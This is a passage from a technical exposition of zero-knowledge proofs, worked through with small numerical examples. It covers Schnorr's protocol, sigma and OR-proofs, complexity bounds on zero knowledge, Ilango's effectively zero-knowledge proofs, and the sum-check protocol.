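Suppose somebody can rewind Alice's program. After receiving the response 3 to the challenge 3, they reset the program to just after it sent the commitment 16 and send the challenge 5 instead. The response is 4 + 35 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. Subtracting one response from the other cancels the nonce, so w = (3 − 6)/(3 − 5), or 3/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, and 3 × 6 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11, Alice's secret. The calculation requires only that both responses pass Bob's check, so it works on any prover that can answer two challenges for one commitment.

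A cheating prover might answer only a few challenges, and the extractor has to find two that it can answer. Damgård pictures a table with a row for each possible outcome of the prover's coin tosses and a column for each challenge. An entry is marked if the prover would pass. The fraction of marked entries, ε, is the prover's success rate. The extractor tries random entries until it finds a mark, which takes 1/ε tries on average. It then keeps the same coin tosses, and therefore the same commitment, and looks for a second mark in that row.

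The extractor could get stuck in a row with only one mark. A row is heavy if at least a fraction ε/2 of its entries have marks. The other rows together contain fewer than half of all marks, so the first mark is in a heavy row more than half the time. If the search takes too long, the extractor abandons the row and starts again. With a 40-bit challenge and a prover that passes one time in a thousand, a heavy row has more than 500 million marks, and the extractor finds a second one after at most about 2,000 tries on average. So anyone with such a program could compute the logarithm in a modest number of runs, which should be impossible in a large group unless the secret is already in the program. Damgård uses a separate search of entire rows for success rates barely above guessing, and gets a knowledge error of exactly 2⁻ᵗ for a t-bit challenge.

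### Why Bob can't extract it

An extractor can obtain w from Alice while Bob learns nothing about it, because the extractor can rewind Alice and Bob can't. Anyone who holds a copy of the prover's program can reset it, whether the program runs on a smart card or is an AI model. Bob gets only one response per commitment, and Alice picks a new nonce each time. The response 3 to the challenge 3 fits every secret from 0 to 10, each with a different nonce. Only the commitment 16 determines the nonce, and Bob would have to solve a discrete logarithm to compute the nonce from it.

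An honest Bob could also have written the whole conversation himself. He first picks the challenge 2 and the response 5 at random, then solves for the commitment a that passes the check. It must satisfy 2⁵ = a × 13² modulo 23, or 9 = a × 8, so a is 4 and the conversation is 4, 2, 5. Real conversations have the same distribution as Bob's, because in both cases, the challenge and the response are independent and uniformly random, and together they determine the commitment.

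Someone impersonating Alice can do the same calculation. They send 4 and hope that Bob's challenge is 2, which happens one time in eleven. With a 72-bit challenge, the chance is 2⁻⁷².

Feige and colleagues noted that the extractor resets the prover to get the secret out of it, while the simulator resets the verifier to avoid questions the simulator can't answer. Bellare and Goldreich add that if a proof of knowledge is zero-knowledge, a single accepting transcript can't be enough to extract a witness.

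If Alice uses a nonce twice, she gives Bob the same information the extractor gets by rewinding. Bob, or anyone listening, sees the commitment 16 in both conversations and does the division above. A larger group doesn't prevent this, because the attack takes only one subtraction of responses, one of challenges and one division. Using a counter as the nonce is just as bad. If Alice's next nonce is 5, her commitment is 9, which anyone can see is 2 × 16 modulo 23. Her response to the challenge 5 is 7, and subtracting 1 gives 6, the response she would have sent with the old nonce. If a card's random-number generator restarts from the same state whenever it loses power, a thief can rewind the card by switching it off and on.

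Even with good nonces, the protocol is provably zero-knowledge only against an honest verifier. Against a dishonest one, the simulator would have to guess the challenge and rewind, as it does for three-colouring, and with 2⁷² possible challenges it would almost never guess right. Schnorr's protocol compresses into a single round the sequential rounds of an earlier protocol by Chaum, Jan-Hendrik Evertse and Jeroen van de Graaf, and the proof that the earlier protocol is zero-knowledge doesn't carry over. Schnorr argued informally that the response is unlikely to reveal anything useful, because the nonce masks it. Damgård writes that nobody knows whether an efficient strategy would let a verifier steal w after many conversations.

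### Sigma protocols

Many other protocols have the same three moves: a commitment a, a random challenge e and a response z. In his doctoral thesis, Ronald Cramer abstracted what they have in common into the concept of a sigma protocol. Besides completeness, a sigma protocol must have two properties. Special soundness means that one can efficiently compute a witness from any two accepting conversations (a, e, z) and (a, e′, z′) with e ≠ e′. Special honest-verifier zero knowledge means that a simulator, given any challenge e, can produce conversations with the same distribution as real ones that contain e. Damgård's argument with the table uses only special soundness, so every sigma protocol with a t-bit challenge is a proof of knowledge with error 2⁻ᵗ.

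The graph isomorphism protocol is a sigma protocol with a one-bit challenge. One of the prover's two possible answers matches H with G₀ and the other matches H with G₁, so together they match G₀ with G₁. Each additional bit of challenge requires the prover to send another graph, whereas the messages in Schnorr's protocol grow only in proportion to the length of the challenge. The three-colouring round lacks special soundness because two answers open at most four vertices. To recover a colouring of the prism's ten vertices, an extractor may have to ask about all fifteen edges.

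With small changes, Schnorr's protocol can prove other facts. For example, Alice can show that two public values have the same logarithm with respect to different bases by using one nonce and one response for both. The number 3 also generates the small group, and 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 2. With the nonce 4, she sends 2⁴ = 16 and the remainder of 3⁴, which is 12. She again answers the challenge 3 with 3. Bob repeats the earlier check and also checks that 3³ and 12 × 2³ = 96 leave the same remainder, 4.

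The simulator for a sigma protocol can also be used to make commitments. To commit to a number e, the committer simulates a conversation with the challenge e and sends only its first message, then later opens the commitment by revealing the rest of the conversation. With Schnorr's protocol, the first message is gᶻ divided by hᵉ, which is a Pedersen commitment with the roles of g and h exchanged. Special soundness makes the commitment binding.

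### Knowing one of two secrets

Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers, in *Proofs of Partial Knowledge and Simplified Design of Witness Hiding Protocols*, showed in 1994 how to prove knowledge of one of two secrets without revealing which. Suppose the public values are 13 and 6, and Alice knows only the logarithm of 13. She runs Schnorr's protocol for both and fakes the one she can't answer:

1. For 6, Alice chooses the challenge 4 and the response 5 in advance and computes the commitment that fits, which is 4. For 13 she uses the nonce 4 as before, which gives the commitment 16. She sends both commitments.
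2. Bob sends a single challenge, say 7.
3. Alice must split 7 into two challenges that add up to 7 modulo 11. She has already used 4 for the faked conversation, so the other is 3, to which she can respond with 3. She sends both challenges and both responses.
4. Bob checks that 3 + 4 = 7 and that both conversations pass. For the value 6, 2⁵ leaves 9, and so does 4 × 6⁴.

The published version splits a string of bits instead of a number. Alice can choose only one of the two challenges freely. If she knew neither logarithm, she would have to fake both conversations, which would require guessing Bob's 7 in advance. If an extractor rewinds her and sends a different total, at least one of the two challenges must change. The extractor then has answers to two different challenges for the same commitment, and can compute the corresponding logarithm.

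Bob can't tell which conversation Alice faked, because every pair of challenges that adds up to 7 is equally likely in both cases. This holds even if he computes his challenge from the commitments, since the commitments look the same whichever secret she knows. The combined protocol is therefore witness indistinguishable against any verifier, although Schnorr's protocol is simulatable only for an honest one. Feige and Shamir's argument about Alice's two passwords shows that the combined protocol is also witness hiding if the logarithms are hard to find. Feige and Shamir had already built such protocols with general zero-knowledge techniques, but this one takes only about twice as much work as Schnorr's.

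The same idea works for any number of secrets. To prove that she knows d of n secrets, Alice fakes n − d conversations, and a secret-sharing scheme determines the other d challenges from Bob's challenge. Cramer and colleagues suggested that employees could use this to act for a company without revealing who they are. The secrets can also be of different kinds, such as a discrete logarithm and a root modulo a number that is hard to factor. *Compressing Proofs of k-Out-Of-n Partial Knowledge* (Attema, Cramer and Fehr, 2020) reports many uses for the one-of-two case, including electronic voting, where a voter must show that a hidden vote is either 0 or 1.

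Damgård uses a proof that someone knows at least one of two secrets to prevent a form of fraud. Alice identifies herself in a shop whose owner secretly relays every message to an accomplice in another shop, where the accomplice is spending Alice's money. Proving that she knows her own secret doesn't prevent this, because the second shop really is communicating with Alice. Instead, she proves that she knows either her own secret or that of the shop she is in. This convinces the first shop's owner, who knows he didn't produce the proof himself, but the second shop rejects it because it doesn't use that shop's key. Alice's phone must use the right shop's key, so Damgård suggests that it display the shop's name for her to check. Her proof is also deniable. The owner could have made the transcript with his own secret, so he can't use it to show others that she was there. A digital signature on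 a challenge would have given him that evidence.

The same construction makes a sigma protocol zero-knowledge even against dishonest verifiers. In Damgård's sketch, Bob generates a fresh public value with its own secret and gives Alice a witness-hiding proof that he knows the secret. Alice then proves that she knows either her own secret or Bob's. The simulator rewinds Bob, extracts his secret and uses it to complete Alice's part. Witness indistinguishability keeps Bob from telling which secret was used. A cheating prover with realistic computing power can't do the same, because Bob's proof doesn't help it find his secret. If the two proofs overlap, the protocol takes four messages.

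## What cannot be proved in zero knowledge, and in how few messages

If one-way functions exist, every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. But the three-colouring protocol behind this theorem gives only computational zero knowledge, relies on an unproven assumption and takes hundreds of messages. Each of these drawbacks is partly unavoidable.

### Statistical zero knowledge and NP

Statistical zero knowledge protects the witness even from a verifier with unlimited computing power. Graph isomorphism has a proof of this kind, but three-colouring almost certainly does not. The reason, which Lance Fortnow found in 1987, is that the simulator for such a proof can also help to show that a statement is false.

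The simulator for the isomorphism protocol tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs and outputs a random shuffle of it, H. If a verifier runs this simulator, sends H to an all-powerful prover and asks how the coin landed, the two are carrying out the shuffling protocol, which proves that the graphs are not isomorphic.

The idea extends to any public-coin protocol with statistical zero knowledge. If the statement is true, simulated conversations have almost the same distribution as real ones, so the verifier's questions in them are almost independent of the prover's earlier messages. If the statement is false, the simulator's accepting conversations can't have this property. Otherwise a cheating prover with unlimited power could work out how the simulator would answer each question, answer the same way and convince the real verifier. So the questions must depend on the messages before them,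 and an all-powerful prover can demonstrate this to a verifier who runs the simulator. (If the simulator rarely produces accepting conversations, the verifier can see that without help.)

Fortnow's proofs that a statement is false need only two messages, in which the verifier sends random bits and the prover replies. AM is the class of problems whose true statements have proofs of this form, and coAM is the class whose false statements do. Every problem with a statistical zero-knowledge proof is therefore in coAM, and William Aiello and Johan Håstad showed that every such problem is also in AM.

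If three-colouring had a statistical zero-knowledge proof, every uncolourable graph would have a two-message proof that it is uncolourable. Ravi Boppana, Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed in 1987 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts statements by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for all". "There is a three-colouring of this graph" is on the first level. "There is a colouring of this graph's first ten vertices such that, for all colourings of the others, some edge joins two vertices of the same colour" is on the second.

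If uncolourability had two-message proofs, a prover could show that some colouring of the ten vertices doesn't extend to the whole graph by sending that colouring and then using two more messages to prove that it doesn't extend. Babai had shown how to rearrange such a three-message proof so that the verifier's random bits come first. The claim "there is a colouring that doesn't extend" is then equivalent to "for all random bits, there is a convincing reply". Once "there is" and "for all" can be reordered in this way, every higher level of the polynomial hierarchy reduces to the second. Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy has infinitely many levels, but a proof of this would also show that P is different from NP.

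This reasoning does not apply to computational zero knowledge, because simulated conversations only need to pass efficient tests. An all-powerful prover can read the three-colouring simulator's commitments and name the one edge with colours at its ends, whether or not the graph has a colouring, so its answer proves nothing. The reasoning also does not apply to arguments. With Pedersen commitments, even an all-powerful prover can't name the edge in either case. Such a prover could cheat the verifier on an uncolourable graph, but the definition of an argument allows this. Hirahara and Nanashima (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Zero Knowledge*, credit Minh-Huyen Nguyen, Shien Jin Ong and Salil Vadhan with showing that one-way functions suffice for statistical zero-knowledge arguments for all of NP.

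### Why zero knowledge requires one-way functions

Rafail Ostrovsky and Avi Wigderson investigated in 1993 whether zero knowledge could rest on something weaker than one-way functions. They found that a zero-knowledge proof for a hard problem already contains a function that is hard to reverse, namely its simulator. Chatterjee, Li and Vasudevan (2026), in *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions*, explain the argument for one-message proofs in which both parties can see a public random string r. The simulator for such a proof takes a statement x and some coin tosses, and outputs both a string r and a proof. Suppose someone had an efficient way to find coin tosses that lead the simulator to a given r. They could then decide whether x is true:

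1. Pick a random string r.
2. Find coin tosses that make the simulator, run on x, output r.
3. Run the simulator with those tosses to get a proof to go with r.
4. Accept x if the verifier would accept the proof.

If x is true, the simulator's output looks like a real string with a real proof, so the verifier almost always accepts. If x is false, the steps amount to an efficient cheating prover, which almost always fails because the proof system is sound. So if the problem is hard, the function from coin tosses to r must be hard to reverse.

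But this gives a separate function for each statement x, and the argument shows only that every efficient attacker fails on some x. Cryptographers call such a family an auxiliary-input one-way function. Alice needs a single function to publish her password with, and she doesn't know which x defeats a given attacker, so the family is of little use to her. Ostrovsky and Wigderson got true one-way functions only from problems that are hard on average, meaning hard on random statements from some source that can be sampled efficiently.

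Hirahara and Nanashima closed this gap for the case where all of NP has zero-knowledge proofs. They showed that if NP is also hard in the worst case (roughly, if some NP problem cannot be solved by polynomial-size circuits, even for only infinitely many input lengths), then one-way functions exist. One-way functions imply both conditions, so the two conditions together are equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. The result also holds for arguments.

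*A Note on Zero-Knowledge for NP and One-Way Functions* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2024) gives a shorter proof. Hard problems with zero-knowledge proofs provide the functions fₓ, by Ostrovsky and Wigderson's theorem. A standard construction turns each fₓ into a pseudorandom generator Gₓ, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that looks random to anyone who can't reverse fₓ. Deciding whether a given string is an output of any of these generators is a problem in NP, with x and the seed as the witness.

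This problem is hard on average even though nobody knows which x is the hard one. Almost no random string is the output of any of the generators, because there are far too few seeds. An algorithm that may reply "don't know" to some strings but otherwise answers correctly must therefore usually answer "no" on random strings, and it can never answer "no" on a generator's output. It would distinguish the output of every generator from random strings, and so reverse every fₓ. The problem has a zero-knowledge proof because all of NP does by assumption, and Liu and colleagues show that this kind of average-case hardness is enough to produce a one-way function.

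These results cover protocols with negligible errors. Protocols with larger errors might need weaker assumptions. One example is a single round of the three-colouring protocol, which has a soundness error of 14/15 on the prism. Such protocols are meaningful only if their completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge errors add up to less than 1. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trivial protocol exists if the errors may add up to 1. In that protocol, a shared random string decides whether the verifier always rejects, the verifier always accepts, or the prover sends the witness.

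Ostrovsky and Wigderson's argument fails before the errors reach this limit, because it counts the zero-knowledge error twice, for the string r and again for the proof. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which the shared string is a single random bit and an honest proof of a true statement repeats it. The simulator always outputs 0 for the shared bit, and 0 or 1 for the proof with equal probability, so the zero-knowledge error is 1/2. The deciding algorithm accepts a true statement only if it picks 0 as the shared bit and the simulator's proof is also 0, which happens a quarter of the time. If the soundness error is also 1/4, the algorithm can accept false statements as often as true ones.

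Chatterjee and colleagues fix this by having the function output the verifier's verdict together with r. The algorithm then looks for coin tosses that lead to both r and an accepting verdict. In the example, it succeeds whenever the shared bit is 0, which is half the time. With this change, one-message protocols with a shared random string yield one-way functions whenever the three errors add up to less than 1. Chakraborty and colleagues prove the same for all public-coin arguments with a fixed number of rounds, as long as the total is bounded away from 1. Both results assume that NP is hard in the worst case and that all of NP has such protocols. So allowing large errors doesn't remove the need for one-way functions, which are enough to build ordinary zero-knowledge arguments with four messages.

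### One message or two

Goldreich and Yair Oren proved in 1994 that the four messages cannot be reduced to one. Suppose Alice could send Bob a single string that proves in zero knowledge that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. The simulator would produce a similar string from the puzzle alone. Anyone could then decide whether a puzzle has a solution by running the simulator and checking its output with Bob's verification program. If the puzzle has a solution, the output must pass about as often as Alice's real proofs, since otherwise the verification program would distinguish the two. If it has none, the output will almost certainly fail, by soundness. One-message zero-knowledge proofs therefore exist only for problems in BPP, which the verifier can solve without a prover.

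Rewinding helps the simulator in interactive proofs, but it can't help this one because the verifier sends no messages. The usual way around the bound is to let both parties use a string published in advance, which the simulator may generate itself.

Ilango (2025), in *Gödel in Cryptography*, notes that the same bound rules out perfect soundness, meaning a soundness error of exactly zero, even in long conversations. If no coin tosses can lead the verifier to accept a false statement, it can fix all its tosses to zero and remain sound, and a conversation without coin tosses reduces to a single message. Any zero-knowledge proof for a hard problem must therefore have some chance, however small, of accepting a false statement.

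Goldreich and Oren's bound also covers two-message protocols, in which the verifier sends a question and the prover replies. Here the proof of the bound depends on auxiliary input. A cheating verifier can receive a question as its auxiliary input and forward it without knowing the coin tosses behind it. If x is true, the simulator for this verifier must produce a good reply from the question alone. We can therefore test whether x is true by tossing the honest verifier's coins, computing its question, giving only the question to the simulator and checking the reply using the coins. If x is false, the simulator fails because it is in the same position as a cheating prover.

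### Three messages and the verifier's code

In a three-message proof, the prover speaks first, as in a sigma protocol. Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that three messages aren't enough for hard problems if the soundness error is negligible and the simulator uses the verifier as a black box. Their cheating verifier chooses its question by applying a pseudorandom function, with a secret key, to the prover's first message. If the simulator rewinds this verifier and sends the same first message, it gets the same question. If it sends a different first message, it gets a new question that looks random, just as it would from a new verifier.

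Suppose the simulator produced accepting conversations about false statements after trying at most t first messages. A cheating prover could run the simulator, forward a randomly chosen one of these messages to the real verifier, and make up the verifier's replies to the others. With probability about 1/t, it would pick the message that appears in the final conversation and convince the verifier. Since t is at most polynomial, this contradicts the assumption that the soundness error is negligible. The simulator therefore fails on false statements but succeeds on true ones, so running it decides the problem.

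The bound doesn't apply to a single round of three-colouring, which takes three messages but has a large soundness error. The bound is tight for arguments, since four messages suffice. A similar proof shows that public-coin protocols with any fixed number of rounds and negligible soundness error have black-box simulators only for problems in BPP. This is a serious restriction, because public-coin verifiers are simple and have no secrets that a cheating prover could learn.

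In 2001, Boaz Barak got around this restriction with a simulator that reads the verifier's program. In simplified form, his protocol for proving x goes as follows:

1. The prover commits to a program. An honest prover commits to a meaningless string.
2. The verifier sends a long random string r.
3. The prover gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that either x is true or the committed program, when run on the commitment from step 1, outputs r.

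To prove a false x, a prover would need to commit to a program that predicts r before the verifier has chosen it, which is practically impossible. The simulator, however, has the cheating verifier's program and commits to that. The verifier computes r from the commitment it receives, so running its program on the commitment outputs r. The simulator therefore has a witness for the second half of step 3 and never needs to rewind. Witness indistinguishability hides which half the witness is for.

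Because the verifier's program may be longer and slower than any bound the protocol could fix in advance, Barak has the prover commit to a short hash of the program and uses an argument in step 3 that stays short however long the program runs. The protocol is public-coin, has a fixed number of rounds and works for all of NP if collision-resistant hash functions exist. It takes more than three messages, so it left open whether reading the verifier's code could also help with three. Nir Bitansky, Yael Kalai and Omer Paneth later constructed three-message arguments from a newer assumption about hash functions. Reading the code can't help with one or two messages, because Goldreich and Oren's proof applies to every simulator.

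### Simulators that can't be ruled out

Ilango gets around the one-message bound by changing the definition of zero knowledge. He requires that nobody can efficiently prove that there is no simulator, whereas the usual definition requires that one exists. He defines a logical system as a polynomial-time program that checks proofs and never accepts a proof of a false statement. ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, is an example if it is sound. A proof is effectively zero-knowledge to a system L if every L-proof that there is no simulator is longer than any polynomial in the security parameter n, which sets the protocol's level of security.

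The construction combines two older ideas. Witness-indistinguishable proofs can consist of a single message and have perfect soundness. Feige, Dror Lapidot and Shamir had shown how to get zero knowledge from witness indistinguishability by proving "x is true or ψ is satisfiable" for some other formula ψ. A formula is satisfiable if some way of setting its variables to true or false makes it true. If ψ is satisfiable, a simulator can use the satisfying assignment as its witness, and if it isn't, the proof is sound. Ilango chooses unsatisfiable formulas ψₙ that L cannot prove unsatisfiable with a short proof. To prove x, the prover uses its witness for x to write a one-message witness-indistinguishable proof that either x is true or ψₙ is satisfiable.

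Since ψₙ is unsatisfiable, the verifier never accepts a false statement. If ψₙ had a satisfying assignment, a circuit with that assignment built in could prove the either-or statement for any x, and no efficient test could distinguish its proofs from the real ones. The circuit would be a simulator. A short L-proof that no simulator exists could therefore be extended to a short L-proof that ψₙ is unsatisfiable. Since ψₙ has no such proof, there is no short L-proof that rules out a simulator. The extension uses the security of the witness-indistinguishable proofs, so Ilango chooses formulas that remain hard when L has this security as an extra axiom.

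This protects Alice by preventing Bob from using her proofs to solve Sudoku puzzles from a source of hard ones, provided that L contains the hardness of those puzzles as an axiom. Suppose Bob had a program that did this. A record of its success rate on such puzzles would show that it works. If a simulator existed, Bob could use it in place of Alice and solve the puzzles alone, which is impossible because they are hard. The record and this argument would together form a short L-proof that there is no simulator. No such short proof exists, so Bob has no such program.

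The same reasoning applies to any property that follows from the existence of a simulator and that one can check by running an experiment on a given attacker. Cryptographers call such properties falsifiable. Ilango shows that for every falsifiable property of zero knowledge, there is a one-message proof for all of NP with that property, perfect soundness and no setup. This gave the first construction of one-message witness-hiding proofs in which the prover and verifier are ordinary efficient algorithms. Benjamin Kuykendall and Mark Zhandry's 2020 construction needed a built-in formula that nobody knew how to compute.

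### The three assumptions

The theorem relies on three unproven assumptions:

- One-message witness-indistinguishable proofs exist for all of NP. Several standard cryptographic assumptions imply this, including one about groups on elliptic curves with a special pairing operation.
- P = BPP, which means that randomness never makes an otherwise hard problem easy. Ilango needs this for the experiments. Bob's success rate on a random sample is only statistical evidence, but if P = BPP, a deterministic computation can estimate the rate, and the record of this computation is a proof.
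- No optimal proof system exists, which Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák conjectured in 1989. A system is optimal if its proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable are never more than polynomially longer than those of any other system. Ilango needs a slightly stronger version that also excludes systems that are optimal only for infinitely many lengths.

The last of these assumptions supplies the formulas ψₙ. It is stronger than the belief that every logical system lacks short proofs for some unsatisfiable formulas, since it implies that an efficient algorithm can produce such formulas for each system. The formulas come from a finite version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong consistent system can't prove its own consistency. Each formula's satisfying assignments are exactly the proofs, at most n symbols long, of a contradiction in some system, so the formula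 is unsatisfiable if the system is consistent. Pudlák found, however, that ZFC does have short proofs that no ZFC proof of length n reaches a contradiction. Ilango's concrete candidate therefore uses a stronger system, ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is consistent. He conjectures that ZFC has no short proofs that these formulas are unsatisfiable.

Ilango also shows that the assumption about optimal systems is necessary for the theorem if there are sufficiently secure injective one-way functions, which never send two inputs to the same output. The witness-indistinguishable proofs are necessary too, because witness indistinguishability is a falsifiable property of zero knowledge.

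Goldreich and Oren's theorem still holds, and assuming that NP is hard, Ilango's proofs have no simulator. L cannot prove this by following Goldreich and Oren's argument, which shows only that either there is no simulator or the verifier sometimes accepts false statements. To rule out the second possibility, L would have to prove that ψₙ is unsatisfiable, which takes too long.

### What is lost

Anyone who receives one of Ilango's proofs can convince others by forwarding it, which isn't possible with the transcript of an interactive zero-knowledge proof. Ilango uses this difference to prove that no single perfectly sound one-message protocol has every falsifiable property of zero knowledge. Suppose Bob receives an output of a pseudorandom generator with a proof that it is one, and wins if he produces any valid proof of the same fact. If the proof had a simulator, he could do almost as well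 with a truly random string, for which the claim is almost always false and no valid proof exists. So zero knowledge would imply that Bob almost always loses, yet he can win by copying the proof. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which provides a different protocol for each property.

The other loss concerns proofs used inside larger protocols. Cryptographers often define the security of such a protocol by requiring a simulator for the whole of it, and a one-message proof without a simulator can't provide that. The protocol can still have every falsifiable consequence of that security, such as that an attacker can't tell which of two messages someone encrypted. In Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets*, the cryptographer Amit Sahai says that it is hard to think of a real-life situation where this would not be good enough. One exception is when people want to be able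 to deny having taken part, as in Damgård's example of a shop whose owner must not be able to show that Alice was there. Ilango doesn't consider this lack of deniability a significant deficiency, because one-message proofs with a published string have it too.

Krajíček (2026), in *A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs*, raises a different objection. The verifier's confidence in the proofs depends on the formulas ψₙ being unsatisfiable, but the system L, which represents what the verifier can prove, cannot prove this efficiently, so the verifier has to assume it. If the verifier adds the unsatisfiability of all the formulas as an axiom, the proofs are no longer zero-knowledge relative to the enlarged system. This does not give Bob a new attack on Alice's puzzles, since what his program can compute doesn't depend on which axioms he accepts. Properties that follow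 from a simulator by a short argument in the original system therefore still hold. But the objection shows that "effectively zero-knowledge" is always relative to a particular set of axioms, whereas a simulator protects the prover whatever the verifier believes.

Krajíček also points out that nobody knows how to construct suitable formulas for a given system, even if they exist. There are several candidates, but no proof that any of them works. He avoids the problem by having the prover and verifier share a random string and derive a formula from it. Under a conjecture about pseudorandom generators, this formula is hard for every system with high probability. The resulting proofs are zero-knowledge in the usual sense, but the shared string is again a form of setup.

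Ilango suggests that such proofs might be useful even if optimal proof systems exist. The Collatz function halves even numbers and sends an odd number n to 3n + 1. A strong version of the Collatz conjecture is that repeating this takes any n to 1 within 100 ln n steps, or at most about 8,900 steps for a 128-bit number. The formula ψ could state that some 128-bit number takes more steps than that. Assuming the underlying cryptography is secure, any successful attack on the secrecy of the proofs would then amount to a proof of the conjecture for all 128-bit numbers, and no such proof is known.

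## Checking a long computation at a few random points

The three-colouring protocol can prove any NP statement, but it needs very many rounds for large ones, because a cheating prover may have only one faulty edge to hide. In a graph with a million edges, the verifier needs almost 28 million rounds to bring the soundness error below 2⁻⁴⁰. Practical systems avoid this by writing the computation as polynomials. A single error then changes a polynomial's value at nearly every point, so a verifier that checks one random point will almost certainly detect it.

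### From a program to equations

The polynomials use arithmetic in a finite field. The examples here use the field of 101 elements, which consists of the numbers 0 to 100 with addition and multiplication modulo 101. Because 101 is prime, division by any number except 0 is also possible. Real systems often use fields with between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements.

An arithmetic circuit is a network of gates, each of which adds or multiplies two field elements. Other operations, such as "if", have to be rewritten as additions and multiplications. Suppose a program takes a secret number a and a secret bit b, and returns a² if b is 1 and 9 if b is 0. Alice claims to know inputs for which it returns 36. If t stands for a², her claim becomes three equations:

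1. b × (b − 1) = 0
2. a × a = t
3. b × (t − 9) = 36 − 9

The first equation forces b to be 0 or 1. The third can't hold if b is 0, so b must be 1 and t must be 36. Alice's witness is a = 6, b = 1 and t = 36. Each equation is a rank-1 constraint, which multiplies one weighted sum of the variables by another and sets the result equal to a third. A program that performs a million multiplications needs about a million of these constraints, while additions need none of their own because they fit inside the weighted sums. The idea of turning any computation into a list of small conditions goes back to the Cook–Levin theorem of the early 1970s, where *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) begins its history.

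The constraints must capture everything the program does. If a programmer forgets the first equation, Alice can "prove" that the program returns 63 by setting a = 6 and b = 2, because 2 × 27 = 63 − 9. The real program can never return 63, because 63 is not a square modulo 101. Field arithmetic also differs from integer arithmetic (11 × 11 is 20 in this field), so circuits for ordinary programs need large fields and extra constraints that keep the numbers small.

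### Two polynomials rarely agree

The polynomial g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3 has the values 3, 3, 4 and 6 at the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). It is the only polynomial with these values in which neither variable has a power higher than 1, and it is called the multilinear extension of the list 3, 3, 4, 6. It also has values at other points, such as g(5,7) = 70 + 5 + 3 = 78. The multilinear extension of a list of a million numbers has only 20 variables.

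If someone changes the 6 to a 7, the extension becomes 3xy + x + 3. It differs from the original extension by xy, which is 0 only if x or y is 0, so the two polynomials agree at only 201 of the 10,201 points in the field. A verifier that compares the two lists at a random position finds the change a quarter of the time, but one that compares the extensions at a random point finds it more than 98% of the time.

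The Schwartz–Zippel lemma generalises this. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, so xy has total degree 2. Katz's *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* states that, over a field F with |F| elements, a nonzero polynomial of total degree d in n variables has at most d·|F|ⁿ⁻¹ zeros. Since there are |F|ⁿ points, a random point is a zero with probability at most d/|F|. Two different polynomials of total degree at most d therefore agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of total degree at most d.

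The proof is by induction on the number of variables. A polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. With more variables, we group the terms by powers of the last one. Let i be the highest power that occurs. Its coefficient is a polynomial of degree at most d − i in the other variables, so it vanishes for at most a fraction (d − i)/|F| of their values. For all other values, we are left with a polynomial of degree i in the last variable, so at most a fraction i/|F| of that variable's values are roots. The total fraction of roots is therefore at most d/|F|.

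### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol in 1990. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of zeros and ones. For g, this sum is 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16. The protocol handles one variable per round:

1. The prover adds up g over both values of y and keeps x as a variable. It sends the result, 4X + 6. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 10, add up to 16.
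2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 5. Since 4 × 5 + 6 = 26, the claim is now that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 26.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y), which is 10Y + 8. The verifier checks that 8 + 18 = 26.
4. The verifier picks another random challenge, say 7. The last message gives 78 at this point, so the verifier computes g(5,7) itself and accepts if it is 78.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 17. The message 4X + 6 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 5X + 6, whose values 6 and 11 add up to 17. Two different lines meet at most once, and these two meet at X = 0. For the challenge 5, the false line gives 31 and the true one 26, so the prover now has to defend the false claim that the remaining sum is 31. It sends 15Y + 8, which passes the check because 8 + 23 = 31. This line meets the true line, 10Y + 8, only at Y = 0. For the challenge 7, the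 false line gives 113, which is 12 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(5,7), gets 78 instead of 12, and rejects.

The prover can choose where each false line meets the true one, but it must choose before it sees the challenge. The challenge therefore lands on that point with probability at most 1/101 in each round, and the probability that this happens in at least one of the two rounds is at most 201/10,201, just under 2/101. If the prover knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 60X + 29, which passes the first check for 17 and gives the true value, 26, at 5, and then finish the protocol honestly. The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise the prover could claim 17 with a polynomial of degree 100 that matches the true line at every point but one.

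For a polynomial in v variables, each with powers up to d, the soundness error is at most vd/|F|. A sum of 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, takes 30 rounds. If d is 2, the prover sends 90 field elements, and in a field of 2¹²⁸ elements the error is below 2⁻¹²². The verifier only does a few additions and multiplications per round and computes the polynomial at one point. The prover would have to add up all the terms anyway, and its work is roughly proportional to their number.

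The sum-check protocol can also check rank-1 constraints. A constraint holds when the difference between its two sides is 0. The verifier picks a random point and asks the prover to show that the multilinear extension of the list of differences is 0 there. This value is a sum of the differences, with weights that depend on the random point. An unweighted sum wouldn't be enough, because errors of 1 and −1 would cancel. If any difference is not 0, the extension is a nonzero polynomial. For a million constraints, its total degree is at most 20, so it is 0 at the random point with probability at most 20/|F|.

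### What interaction can prove

Lund and his co-authors used the protocol to prove how many assignments satisfy a logical formula. They turned the formula into a polynomial by replacing "y and z" with yz, "y or z" with y + z − yz and "not y" with 1 − y. For example, "x or not y" becomes 1 − y + xy, which is 1 for three of the four assignments and 0 for the other. The polynomial's sum over all assignments is the number that satisfy the formula, provided the field is large enough that the count doesn't wrap around. The verifier has the formula, so it can evaluate the polynomial gate by gate for the final check.

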